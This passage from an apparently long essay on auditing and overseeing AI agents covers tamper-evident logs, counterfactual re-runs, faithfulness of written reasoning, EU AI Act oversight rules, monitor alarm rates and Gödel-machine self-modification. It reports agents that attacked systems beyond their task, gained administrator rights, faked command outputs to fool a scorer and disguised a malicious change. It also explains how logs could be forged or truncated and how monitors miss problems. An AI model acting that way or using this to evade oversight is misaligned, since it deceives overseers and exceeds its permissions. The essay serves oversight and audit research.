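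When logs are missing, an auditor can still work out which agent wrote which passage if each agent's text carries a hidden statistical pattern. This method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly, but only 21% to 25% after the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, although rival methods scored below 5%, so the measure may be stricter than the comparison with guessing suggests. Nian and colleagues rightly treat the technique as a last resort, not a substitute for a log.

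### A log with three entries

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence integrity: a record that anyone can change unnoticed, one that accepts only additions, one whose entries form a hash chain, and one that also carries digital signatures.

Each entry's hash, or fingerprint, depends on the previous entry's fingerprint, as in Ng and colleagues' record of events. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but simple arithmetic is enough to show the principle. To get each new fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the number of files in the new entry, and keep the last two digits. For the first entry, we use 0 as the previous fingerprint.

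| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent asks to delete 40 files | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2. The manager consents to 25 | 7 × 40 + 25 = 305 | 05 |
| 3. The harness deletes 40 | 7 × 5 + 40 = 75 | 75 |

The log shows that the harness deleted 15 files without consent. If somebody changed the 25 to 40 to hide this, the second fingerprint should be 20 and the third 80, which would not match the stored values of 05 and 75.

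A careful forger would recalculate both fingerprints and store 20 and 80, so that the altered log is consistent. Nobody can detect the change unless somebody out of the forger's reach has kept the original final fingerprint, 75. A digital signature offers similar protection. The log's keeper signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A forger without the secret key can't sign the new values. But if the agent can use the key, or if the company under investigation holds it, the signature is much weaker evidence.

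Someone could also cheat by deleting the end of the log. Entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3, so an auditor needs to know from another source how long the log was. In the toy arithmetic, changing the 25 to 125 also leaves every fingerprint the same, but nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

If the hash function is good and the signing key is secure, an auditor can establish that nobody altered the log after the keeper signed it. She still can't tell whether the log is complete, because the chain stays intact when an action bypasses the harness. She also can't tell whether the entries are true, because the signature is valid even if the harness made 40 deletions and recorded 25.

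At least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts, about 7% of those METR examined, show a command or result that differs from what happened. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the output. Hashing and signing these transcripts would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. The agents were experimenting with ways to deceive a scorer they imagined, and METR saw little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

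All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests. METR also looked for subtler ones and found none, which is somewhat reassuring. But an earlier search for deception missed all the false entries. The later search still missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, so the 7% figure is a minimum.

A chain of hashes could have shown whether the message board had been altered. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator's rights on the machines that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. If somebody outside OpenAI had received a hash of the board on 13 July, METR could have checked for later changes instead of estimating how likely they were.

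Checking whether a log is complete requires a second source. The manager can compare the harness's log with the file server's own list of deletions, much as METR compared the board with the transcripts. A legal duty to keep logs, like the EU AI Act's for high-risk systems, is more useful if there is a second source to check them against.

### Why the agents attacked

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and note every reason they gave. It found that 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it, 89 cited solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 cited passwords or shared equipment, and only 21 cited helping other agents. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to name one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

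METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn about the scorer, not to steal answers. This fits with the fact that many of them were already convinced their tasks had no legitimate solution. But METR had no time to inspect the classifications carefully, and it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

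Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst adds to the doubt, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The rest ran on an internal OpenAI model. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. However, nobody could have gone through this much material in six days without AI help.

Even a perfect classification would show only which reasons the agents wrote down. They gave an average of 3.7 reasons each, and the transcripts can't show which of those reasons would have been enough on its own for an agent to act.

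### Showing a decision again and making it again

It isn't always clear which of the three kinds of replay a product offers. *AgentWall* advertises a record for "audit and replay", and its replay shows the user the stored sequence of proposals, rule decisions, approvals and results. For the wholesaler, that sequence would show which rule allowed a deletion and who approved it, but not why the agent proposed deleting a contract. METR's audit also relied on stored records.

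Rerunning the decision requires the same model, instructions and files. The tester should use a copy of the folder that still contains the forty files, since they are gone from the original, and working on a copy also protects the original data. Even then, the agent may act differently than it did the first time.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called temperature determines how often it picks a lower-scoring token. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring one, so there is no deliberate randomness. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text from one run to the next.

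Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

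This happens because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of addition therefore changes the result slightly, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a slight change can affect which one scores higher.

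In common software, the order of the sums depends on how many users' requests the server is handling together. The wholesaler's agent might therefore choose a different word because other people were using the same server. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that the order stays the same however many requests arrive together. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the first version of the fix took about twice as long as the usual software, and an improved version took about 1.6 times as long.

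Small differences matter more for agents than for single answers, since each action affects what the agent sees next. If every step has a 1% chance of turning out differently, 63% of 100-step runs will differ somewhere. Re-running an agent exactly therefore requires repeatable arithmetic and the stored outputs of all its tools. If the temperature was above zero, it also requires the random numbers the model used.

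If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, an auditor can re-run it to check whether a recorded output came from that model. A mismatch would mean that something in the record or the set-up is wrong. But even a perfect match would not show what produced the decision.

### Changing one thing

A claim about why an agent made a decision implies that the agent would have decided differently without that reason. An investigator can test the claim as Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the shutdown instructions, by changing only that reason and running the case again. Suppose the manager thinks the agent deleted a contract because its file name looked like a price list's. She runs the original case 100 times in a copy of the folder, and the agent deletes the file 90 times. She then changes only the file name, to "contract", and runs the case another 100 times, and the agent deletes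 the file 15 times. The name clearly made a difference. If she had tried the new name only once and the agent had kept the file, that might have been chance, because it also kept the file in 10 of the original runs.

The method can mislead when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose it would delete any file that is more than two years old and also any file in a folder called "old". If the tester changes only the date, the agent still deletes the file because of the folder, and the reverse happens if she changes only the folder. She might conclude that neither mattered, when changing both would have saved the file. The agents at Hugging Face, with their several reasons each, could easily produce this kind of error. (The same comparison can also test a proposed change to an agent before it becomes permanent.)

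METR's explanation of the attack could be tested in a simulation. One group of agents would get the original set-up, and another would also get credible evidence that no scorer reads their transcripts. If METR is right that the agents attacked mainly to learn about the scorer, far fewer in the second group should attack. If about as many still did, interest in the scorer was probably not necessary for the attack.

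METR couldn't run this test on the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Disabling a model that has just taken part in an attack is a sensible precaution, but auditors need a secure way to run it later. Somebody could try the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it might behave differently from the internal model.

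### Reasons on record and reasons at work

Auditors often cannot re-run an incident with something changed, so they rely on the reasoning that models write down. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor this reasoning an important part of its safety strategy, and says it may also help reveal a model's goals and its reasons for acting. How well it does this depends on whether the written reasons determined the action.

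Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

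The experiment compared an altered re-run with a written record, and the two often didn't match. Both models are now old, and a multiple-choice question is easy enough to answer without writing much down. A long attack forces a model to plan in writing, so its written reasoning probably reveals more. The experiment still shows that an auditor shouldn't assume a reason was absent just because it's missing from the written record.

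That affects METR's finding that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", with some risking failure at their own tasks to get information for others. GPT-5.6 Sol found this motive in the reasoning of only 21 of the 100 attackers it studied. Few of them may have attacked to help others, or helping may have been such a strong habit that they seldom mentioned it. The second explanation would fit METR's observation that many joined a team without much deliberation.

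In other respects, the agents' written reasoning was unusually frank. They discussed cheating, and many acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR looked for evidence that agents planned to falsify their reasoning and found none, even though the agents were eager to falsify the record of their actions. METR suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on written reasoning may have left them unconcerned about who might read it. This makes their admissions credible, because they had nothing to gain from inventing them.

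In September 2026 OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased. If a model writes down less of what determines its actions, its stored transcripts are weaker evidence of its motives, and future auditors will need to rely more on altered re-runs.

### Stopping without destroying the evidence

An audit also depends on which records survive a stop. On 6 July, after agents had broken into one of its internal systems, OpenAI replaced that system with a fresh copy. The replacement erased an earlier message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including several of the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them but doesn't know which one. The log should record every stop, including who or what ordered it and what was running at the time.

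The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance in October 2026 on preserving evidence while stopping an agent. The two aims can conflict. Cutting the power stops everything at once but loses whatever was only in the machine's memory. Leaving the machine on preserves the memory, but programs the agent started may keep deleting files or overwriting logs.

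In the wholesaler's office, the harness could first withdraw the agent's access to the model, the folder and the network. It could then freeze the agent's programs, copy their memory, the folder and the log, and send the last fingerprint to somebody outside the company before shutting the machine down. If the agent is sending wrong prices to customers and nothing else will stop it quickly, the manager should cut the power, even though this loses evidence. She loses much less if the runtime has been writing each log entry to a separate machine before the agent takes the action it describes, because the log then survives a sudden stop, complete up to the last action.

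## Human review: the European rule and the limits of the reviewer

Many of the safeguards described so far ultimately depend on a human reviewer, and therefore on the sixth assumption, that the reviewer understands the request and is free to refuse it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this assumption a legal requirement.

### What Article 14 requires

The article covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that tidies the wholesaler's price lists isn't high-risk, but one that rejects all but 40 of 400 applicants for ten driver jobs would be. The office manager would oversee that agent.

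According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must deliver it in a form that enables her to do five things:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret that output correctly;
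- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

The fifth point requires more than an interrupt key, because an agent that stops with 6,000 orders missing from the new database has not halted in a safe state.

The company that uses the system, called the deployer, must also appoint overseers who have the competence, training and authority for the job, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law permits exceptions for police and border authorities.

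Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives the purposes of these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping* gives the deployer's minimum storage period as six months. The article doesn't list the fields a hiring agent's log must contain, so a log might show every rejection but not whether anybody read the application first, a gap that Nian and colleagues warn about.

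Companies don't have to comply with any of this yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU rushed through an amendment to postpone them, which took effect six days before that deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law regulates. The article therefore has no enforcement record to show how well it works, but we can compare it with a philosophical account of control and with evidence about how reviewers behave.

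### Being in the loop and being in control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to make sense of the demand by campaigners and governments for such control over autonomous weapons. They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because her whole job might be to press a button whenever a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions, both adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility.

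Their first condition, which they call tracking, is that the whole system of software, interface and people must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It got the answers right, but it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The hiring agent might similarly learn to reject anyone with a two-year gap in employment, because such gaps went with unreliability in the old data. It would then be tracking employment gaps instead of the reliability the manager wants, and would reject a reliable driver who had spent two years looking after her father.

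The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designed or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

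Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A driverless car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists can't enter. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control of it.

Article 14 does fairly well on tracing because it requires the provider to make the system's limits understandable to the overseer, which directly addresses the gap between programmers and commanders. But it does not cover whether the overseer realises that she will have to answer for the results. The deployer's duty to give her authority comes close to covering this, but she can have the power to stop the agent without being responsible for failing to stop it.

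Article 14 does less for tracking. It adds a person who can correct the agent, but she and the agent together respond to her reasons only if she notices the agent's mistakes. In the hiring case, the mistakes are among the 360 rejected applications, which the wholesaler bought the agent to avoid reading. Other parts of the Act cover data quality and system accuracy, so the law as a whole requires more than Article 14 does.

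### Do people notice?

People who supervise an automated system often miss its mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, but they knew the gauges were more reliable. These students made errors of omission, responding to only 59% of the events the aid failed to mention, compared with 97% for students without an aid. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time even though the gauges contradicted the aid.

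In a follow-up study, Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This is a problem for the article's second point, because knowing about the bias may lead a manager to question a strange recommendation but won't help her notice something the agent left out. Pairs of people also did no better than individuals, which casts some doubt on the two-person check for biometric matches, though the pairs in the experiment worked together and the law requires two separate checks.

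One reply to this evidence is that the bias depends on the conditions. In another of the group's experiments, people who had to account for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. The part of the tracing condition that Article 14 leaves out may therefore have practical as well as moral value.

Second, experienced staff can do better than students. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had made a program show wrong risk scores for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They knew the work and had information about the case besides the score. A manager who sees only the agent's one-line reason for each rejection has much less information, but if she opens the application, her position is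 more like theirs.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that it can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies and finds two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can cite the overseer as a safeguard when it adopts an algorithm and then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

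Lack of time makes this worse. Green has since pointed out that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

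Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

Article 14 partly answers Green's objection. Its second paragraph aims oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't use the overseer to excuse a bad system. This addresses the legal side of his objection better than the practical side. If the manager signs off 360 rejections without reading them, the wholesaler can still tell a disappointed applicant that a person made the decision. The evidence Green demands would help here, and it needn't be expensive to gather. The wholesaler could add 20 good applications that the agent is known to reject, and count how many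 of those rejections the manager overturns.

### How people review agents now

The best figures come from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops or somebody stops it.)

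Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but someone who no longer approves actions beforehand can correct a mistake only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if users were paying less attention overall. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Danger isn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand.

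The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is useful, but it is weak evidence that the agent recognises when it must stop. It was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, and asking for approval before acting in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

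People review less of the work as it gets harder to follow. Among the actions of agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks.

Human review is also spread thinner as the amount of work grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The company reached its target after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as before, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

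| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People commented on more pull requests, about 65 instead of 39, but most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

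Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were good at it. He and colleagues accept these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that they miss some defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The figures are reassuring about common mistakes that show up quickly, but they are very weak evidence about rare and serious ones, which are the main reason for having a person in a safety runtime.

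Evidence from public software projects is mixed on how carefully people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code, which may mean that when people do review an AI's work, they review it quite thoroughly.

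### Nine real alarms among 509

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's requests to users. We can't tell from an approval rate whether users are paying attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were harmful.

The rarity of harm also makes a reviewer's job difficult when a monitor selects what she sees. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and, by mistake, 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 10 harmful actions it flags 9 and misses 1. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 500. The probability that an alarm is genuine is therefore

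9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

A reviewer who dismissed all 509 alarms without reading them would be right 98% of the time. Reading them at one minute each would take eight and a half hours.

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms per day | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | about 509 | 1.8% |
| 99% | 5% | about 509 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | about 59 | 15% |
| 80% | 0.1% | about 18 | 44% |

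Making the monitor more sensitive barely changes what the reviewer faces, but reducing false alarms changes it a great deal. It may even be worth missing more harmful actions to have fewer false alarms. Suppose the reviewer recognises 60% of the genuine problems when she has 509 alarms to check, but 95% when she has 18. She would then stop an average of 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 harmful actions a day with the first monitor and 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 with the last. These recognition rates are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones with planted cases, and should do so before choosing the more sensitive monitor.

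Tying review to reversibility, as the Singapore group proposes, would also reduce the demands on the reviewer's attention. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. If she had to approve only those, 10,000 actions a day would produce 80 requests.

Some developers now let a program decide most permission requests. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that Claude Code's automatic mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, because people get confirmation fatigue. But he notes that the automatic mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He also worries that an attacker could hide instructions in something the agent reads.

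### Half an hour to clear an alarm

OpenAI changed what happens when reviewers can't decide whether an alarm is real. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule for the most serious alerts, those that indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The system also has a target of issuing the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the problem. A run could therefore continue for an hour after detection without breaking either limit.

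Normally a reviewer has to know that something is wrong before she stops an agent's work. OpenAI's rule makes stopping the default, so she can let the work continue only if she knows that nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent in a training run contacts a server that nobody on the team recognises. Normally the run would go on, because the staff have no proof of an attack. Under OpenAI's rule, they have to find out who owns the server, what the agent sent there and whether its task required the contact. If they can't do that in half an hour, they have enough reason to pause the run.

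This makes good records more valuable, because a reviewer can clear a false alarm quickly only if the runtime shows her what the agent did and was permitted to do. It also interrupts harmless work when reviewers are unsure. If they couldn't resolve a third of the 509 alarms in the example, they would have to pause about 170 activities a day, and only three of those pauses would prevent harm. With "continue" as the default, the three harmful actions would go ahead. OpenAI sensibly applied the rule only to its most serious alerts.

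Stopping by default also makes some errors of omission harmless, because a reviewer who overlooks an alert or is away causes a delay instead of an unchecked attack. This works only if the pause is automatic. OpenAI's rule leaves it to staff to order the pause, and in September 2026 a run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert. The monitor that OpenAI built in July for its long-running model is safer in this respect, because it can pause a session and then let the user decide whether to continue.

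Even when the pause is automatic, a reviewer can feel pressure to dismiss an alert. She may know that a pause will lose her colleagues an expensive day of training, or that her boss is waiting for the result, and she may then interpret "conclusively" too loosely. Somebody else should therefore check a sample of the dismissed alerts afterwards.

Article 14 gives the overseer the power to stop a system but doesn't specify what should happen if she does nothing. Suppose the hiring agent's 360 rejection letters are due to go out on Friday, and the manager hasn't looked at them. If they go out anyway, nobody has decided to reject those applicants, and it may be impossible to trace the decision to anyone. If they can't go out without her approval, she can still release all 360 with one click, but the log will record that she did, and she knows she may have to explain it.

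## Self-modification allowed only by proof: the Gödel machine

A manager who can't keep up with 360 rejection letters will have even more trouble reviewing the changes an agent makes to its own program, because one change can affect every later decision. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed replacing the reviewer with a mathematical proof. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

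The Gödel machine drops the seventh assumption, that the agent cannot alter whatever enforces the rules. It has no kernel, and it may rewrite even the code that requires a proof. The only protection is that the machine must first prove that it would do better without this code.

### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its job, such as a learning algorithm that tidies the wholesaler's folder. It also has a list of axioms, which are statements taken as true without proof. They describe the machine's starting code, how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what the designers know about the machine's surroundings, and the utility u, which is typically the expected total reward over the machine's remaining life.

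A proof searcher runs many small programs that build proofs line by line. Each line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a valid rule, or record what the machine's memory contains, so an invalid step can't get in. The searcher pairs each proof with a candidate rewrite and looks for a last line of this form:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

When the machine finds such a proof, it changes a single bit, the switch, from 0 to 1 and hands control to the rewrite. The theorem applies to a particular moment, t₁, because checking takes time and a rewrite that is useful now may be useless later. If too little time is left before t₁, the machine doesn't switch.

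Suppose that keeping the present code forever is worth 100 and a rewrite the searcher has just found is worth 110. The searcher may well find a better rewrite next week, which makes waiting worth 120. A greedy program would switch now because 110 is more than 100. The Gödel machine would not, because the value of not switching includes everything the searcher might find later, so the machine would have to prove that 110 is more than 120. Schmidhuber therefore calls every switch the machine makes globally optimal.

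The theorem shows only that the rewrite is better than waiting for this searcher, with these axioms and this hardware, to find something else. The rewrite may not be the best possible program. The machine doesn't make any improvement that it can't prove is useful. Schmidhuber accepts this limit because, he says, humans can't do much without a proof either. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them.

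### Why nobody has built a practical one

The searcher divides its time among possible proof-building programs, giving shorter ones more. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search takes about 10²³ steps, or roughly three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber hoped to shorten the search by adding useful theorems to the axioms, but didn't specify which ones. A modern theorem prover would find many proofs far faster, so the search may not be the hardest part.

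The axioms about the surroundings are harder to supply. Schmidhuber points out that limited rewrites are often easier to justify than total ones. For example, an agent with an empty fridge might prove at 8:00 p.m. that it should leave for a supermarket that closes at 8:30, without working out the best route. But even this proof needs an axiom about the shop's opening hours, and the wholesaler's agent would need axioms about customers, contracts and what the manager wants. If any of these axioms is false, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

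Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying learners, which did run, used a less demanding test. They undid any change to themselves that had not led to a faster gain in reward.

### Trusting a successor's proofs

Even with perfect axioms and unlimited time, the machine would also have difficulty approving a faster version of itself that has the same proof checker. It would have to predict what the new version will do, and the new version will act on proofs that nobody has found yet.

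*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) treats an agent as something that its environment computes, so its future versions are part of the world it has to predict. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this idea to a simple agent. An untrusted component suggests an action with a proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default, such as doing nothing. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the default if the proof is missing or invalid. Anyone who believes that the verifier's theory proves only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as the default.

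The agent has difficulty using the same reasoning to approve a successor of the same design. Let T be the verifier's theory.

1. The successor will depart from the default only if T proves that the action is good enough.
2. The present agent can't check those proofs, because they don't exist yet. It needs a general principle: if T proves a statement, the statement is true.
3. The present agent also reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself.
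4. The principle covers every statement, including 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so with the principle it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, which amounts to proving its own consistency.
5. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind, if it includes ordinary arithmetic, can't prove its own consistency.

Either T can't prove the principle, in which case the agent can't approve its successor, or T is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that every action is good enough.

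A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 strengthens this. For any statement A, if T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true", then T can prove A itself. Let A be "deleting the contracts is harmless". Gödel's method of self-reference lets us build a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to "if T proves L, then A".

Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so T also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L, T proves A, and by our assumption A is then true. T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that if it proves L, then A. That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T also proves that it proves L, and therefore proves A. T has now proved that deleting the contracts is harmless without anyone having examined them.

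Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares argue that allowing an agent to trust its successors is dangerous even outside formal logic. For example, an agent's only goal might be to have a certain button pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will be pressed anyway, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

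The Löbian obstacle prevents this procrastination paradox, because an agent that can't trust its successor presses the button now. A good remedy for the obstacle has to allow safe rewrites without bringing the paradox back. Schmidhuber suggests that working with probabilities avoids certain problems of consistency, and Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to use probabilities to get round the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system Christiano and colleagues built is subject to almost the same paradox.

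The Gödel machine has a further problem because its default is to carry on as a Gödel machine. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might approve any rewrite, and by luck it might pick the best possible program. It can't prove that this won't happen, so Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it can't prove any rewrite strictly better than carrying on. To do so, it would need to prove that its theory is consistent, which Schmidhuber's theorem assumes.

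### Two partial answers

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles. One approach in the paper uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is standard set theory, T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆.

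However, each successor has a weaker theory than the last. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can't justify an eighth in this way. A designer could start at T₁₀₀₀, but the number of rewrites would still be finite.

Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories in which each one can trust the next, but only about statements saying that some computer-checkable condition holds at every step. One such condition is "up to step n, the agent has deleted no contract without consent". The claim that a button will eventually go down doesn't have this form, because no amount of waiting could show it to be false.

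With this sequence, an agent can justify any number of rewrites. But its designers have to express its goal as a sum of computable rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less and less. Fallenstein and Soares consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

The obstacle is limited to cases where an agent has to approve successors that will act on proofs of their own. Programmers often prove facts about particular programs, and an agent doesn't need general trust in T to approve a successor that won't act on new proofs.

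### An agent with a chance to change its goal

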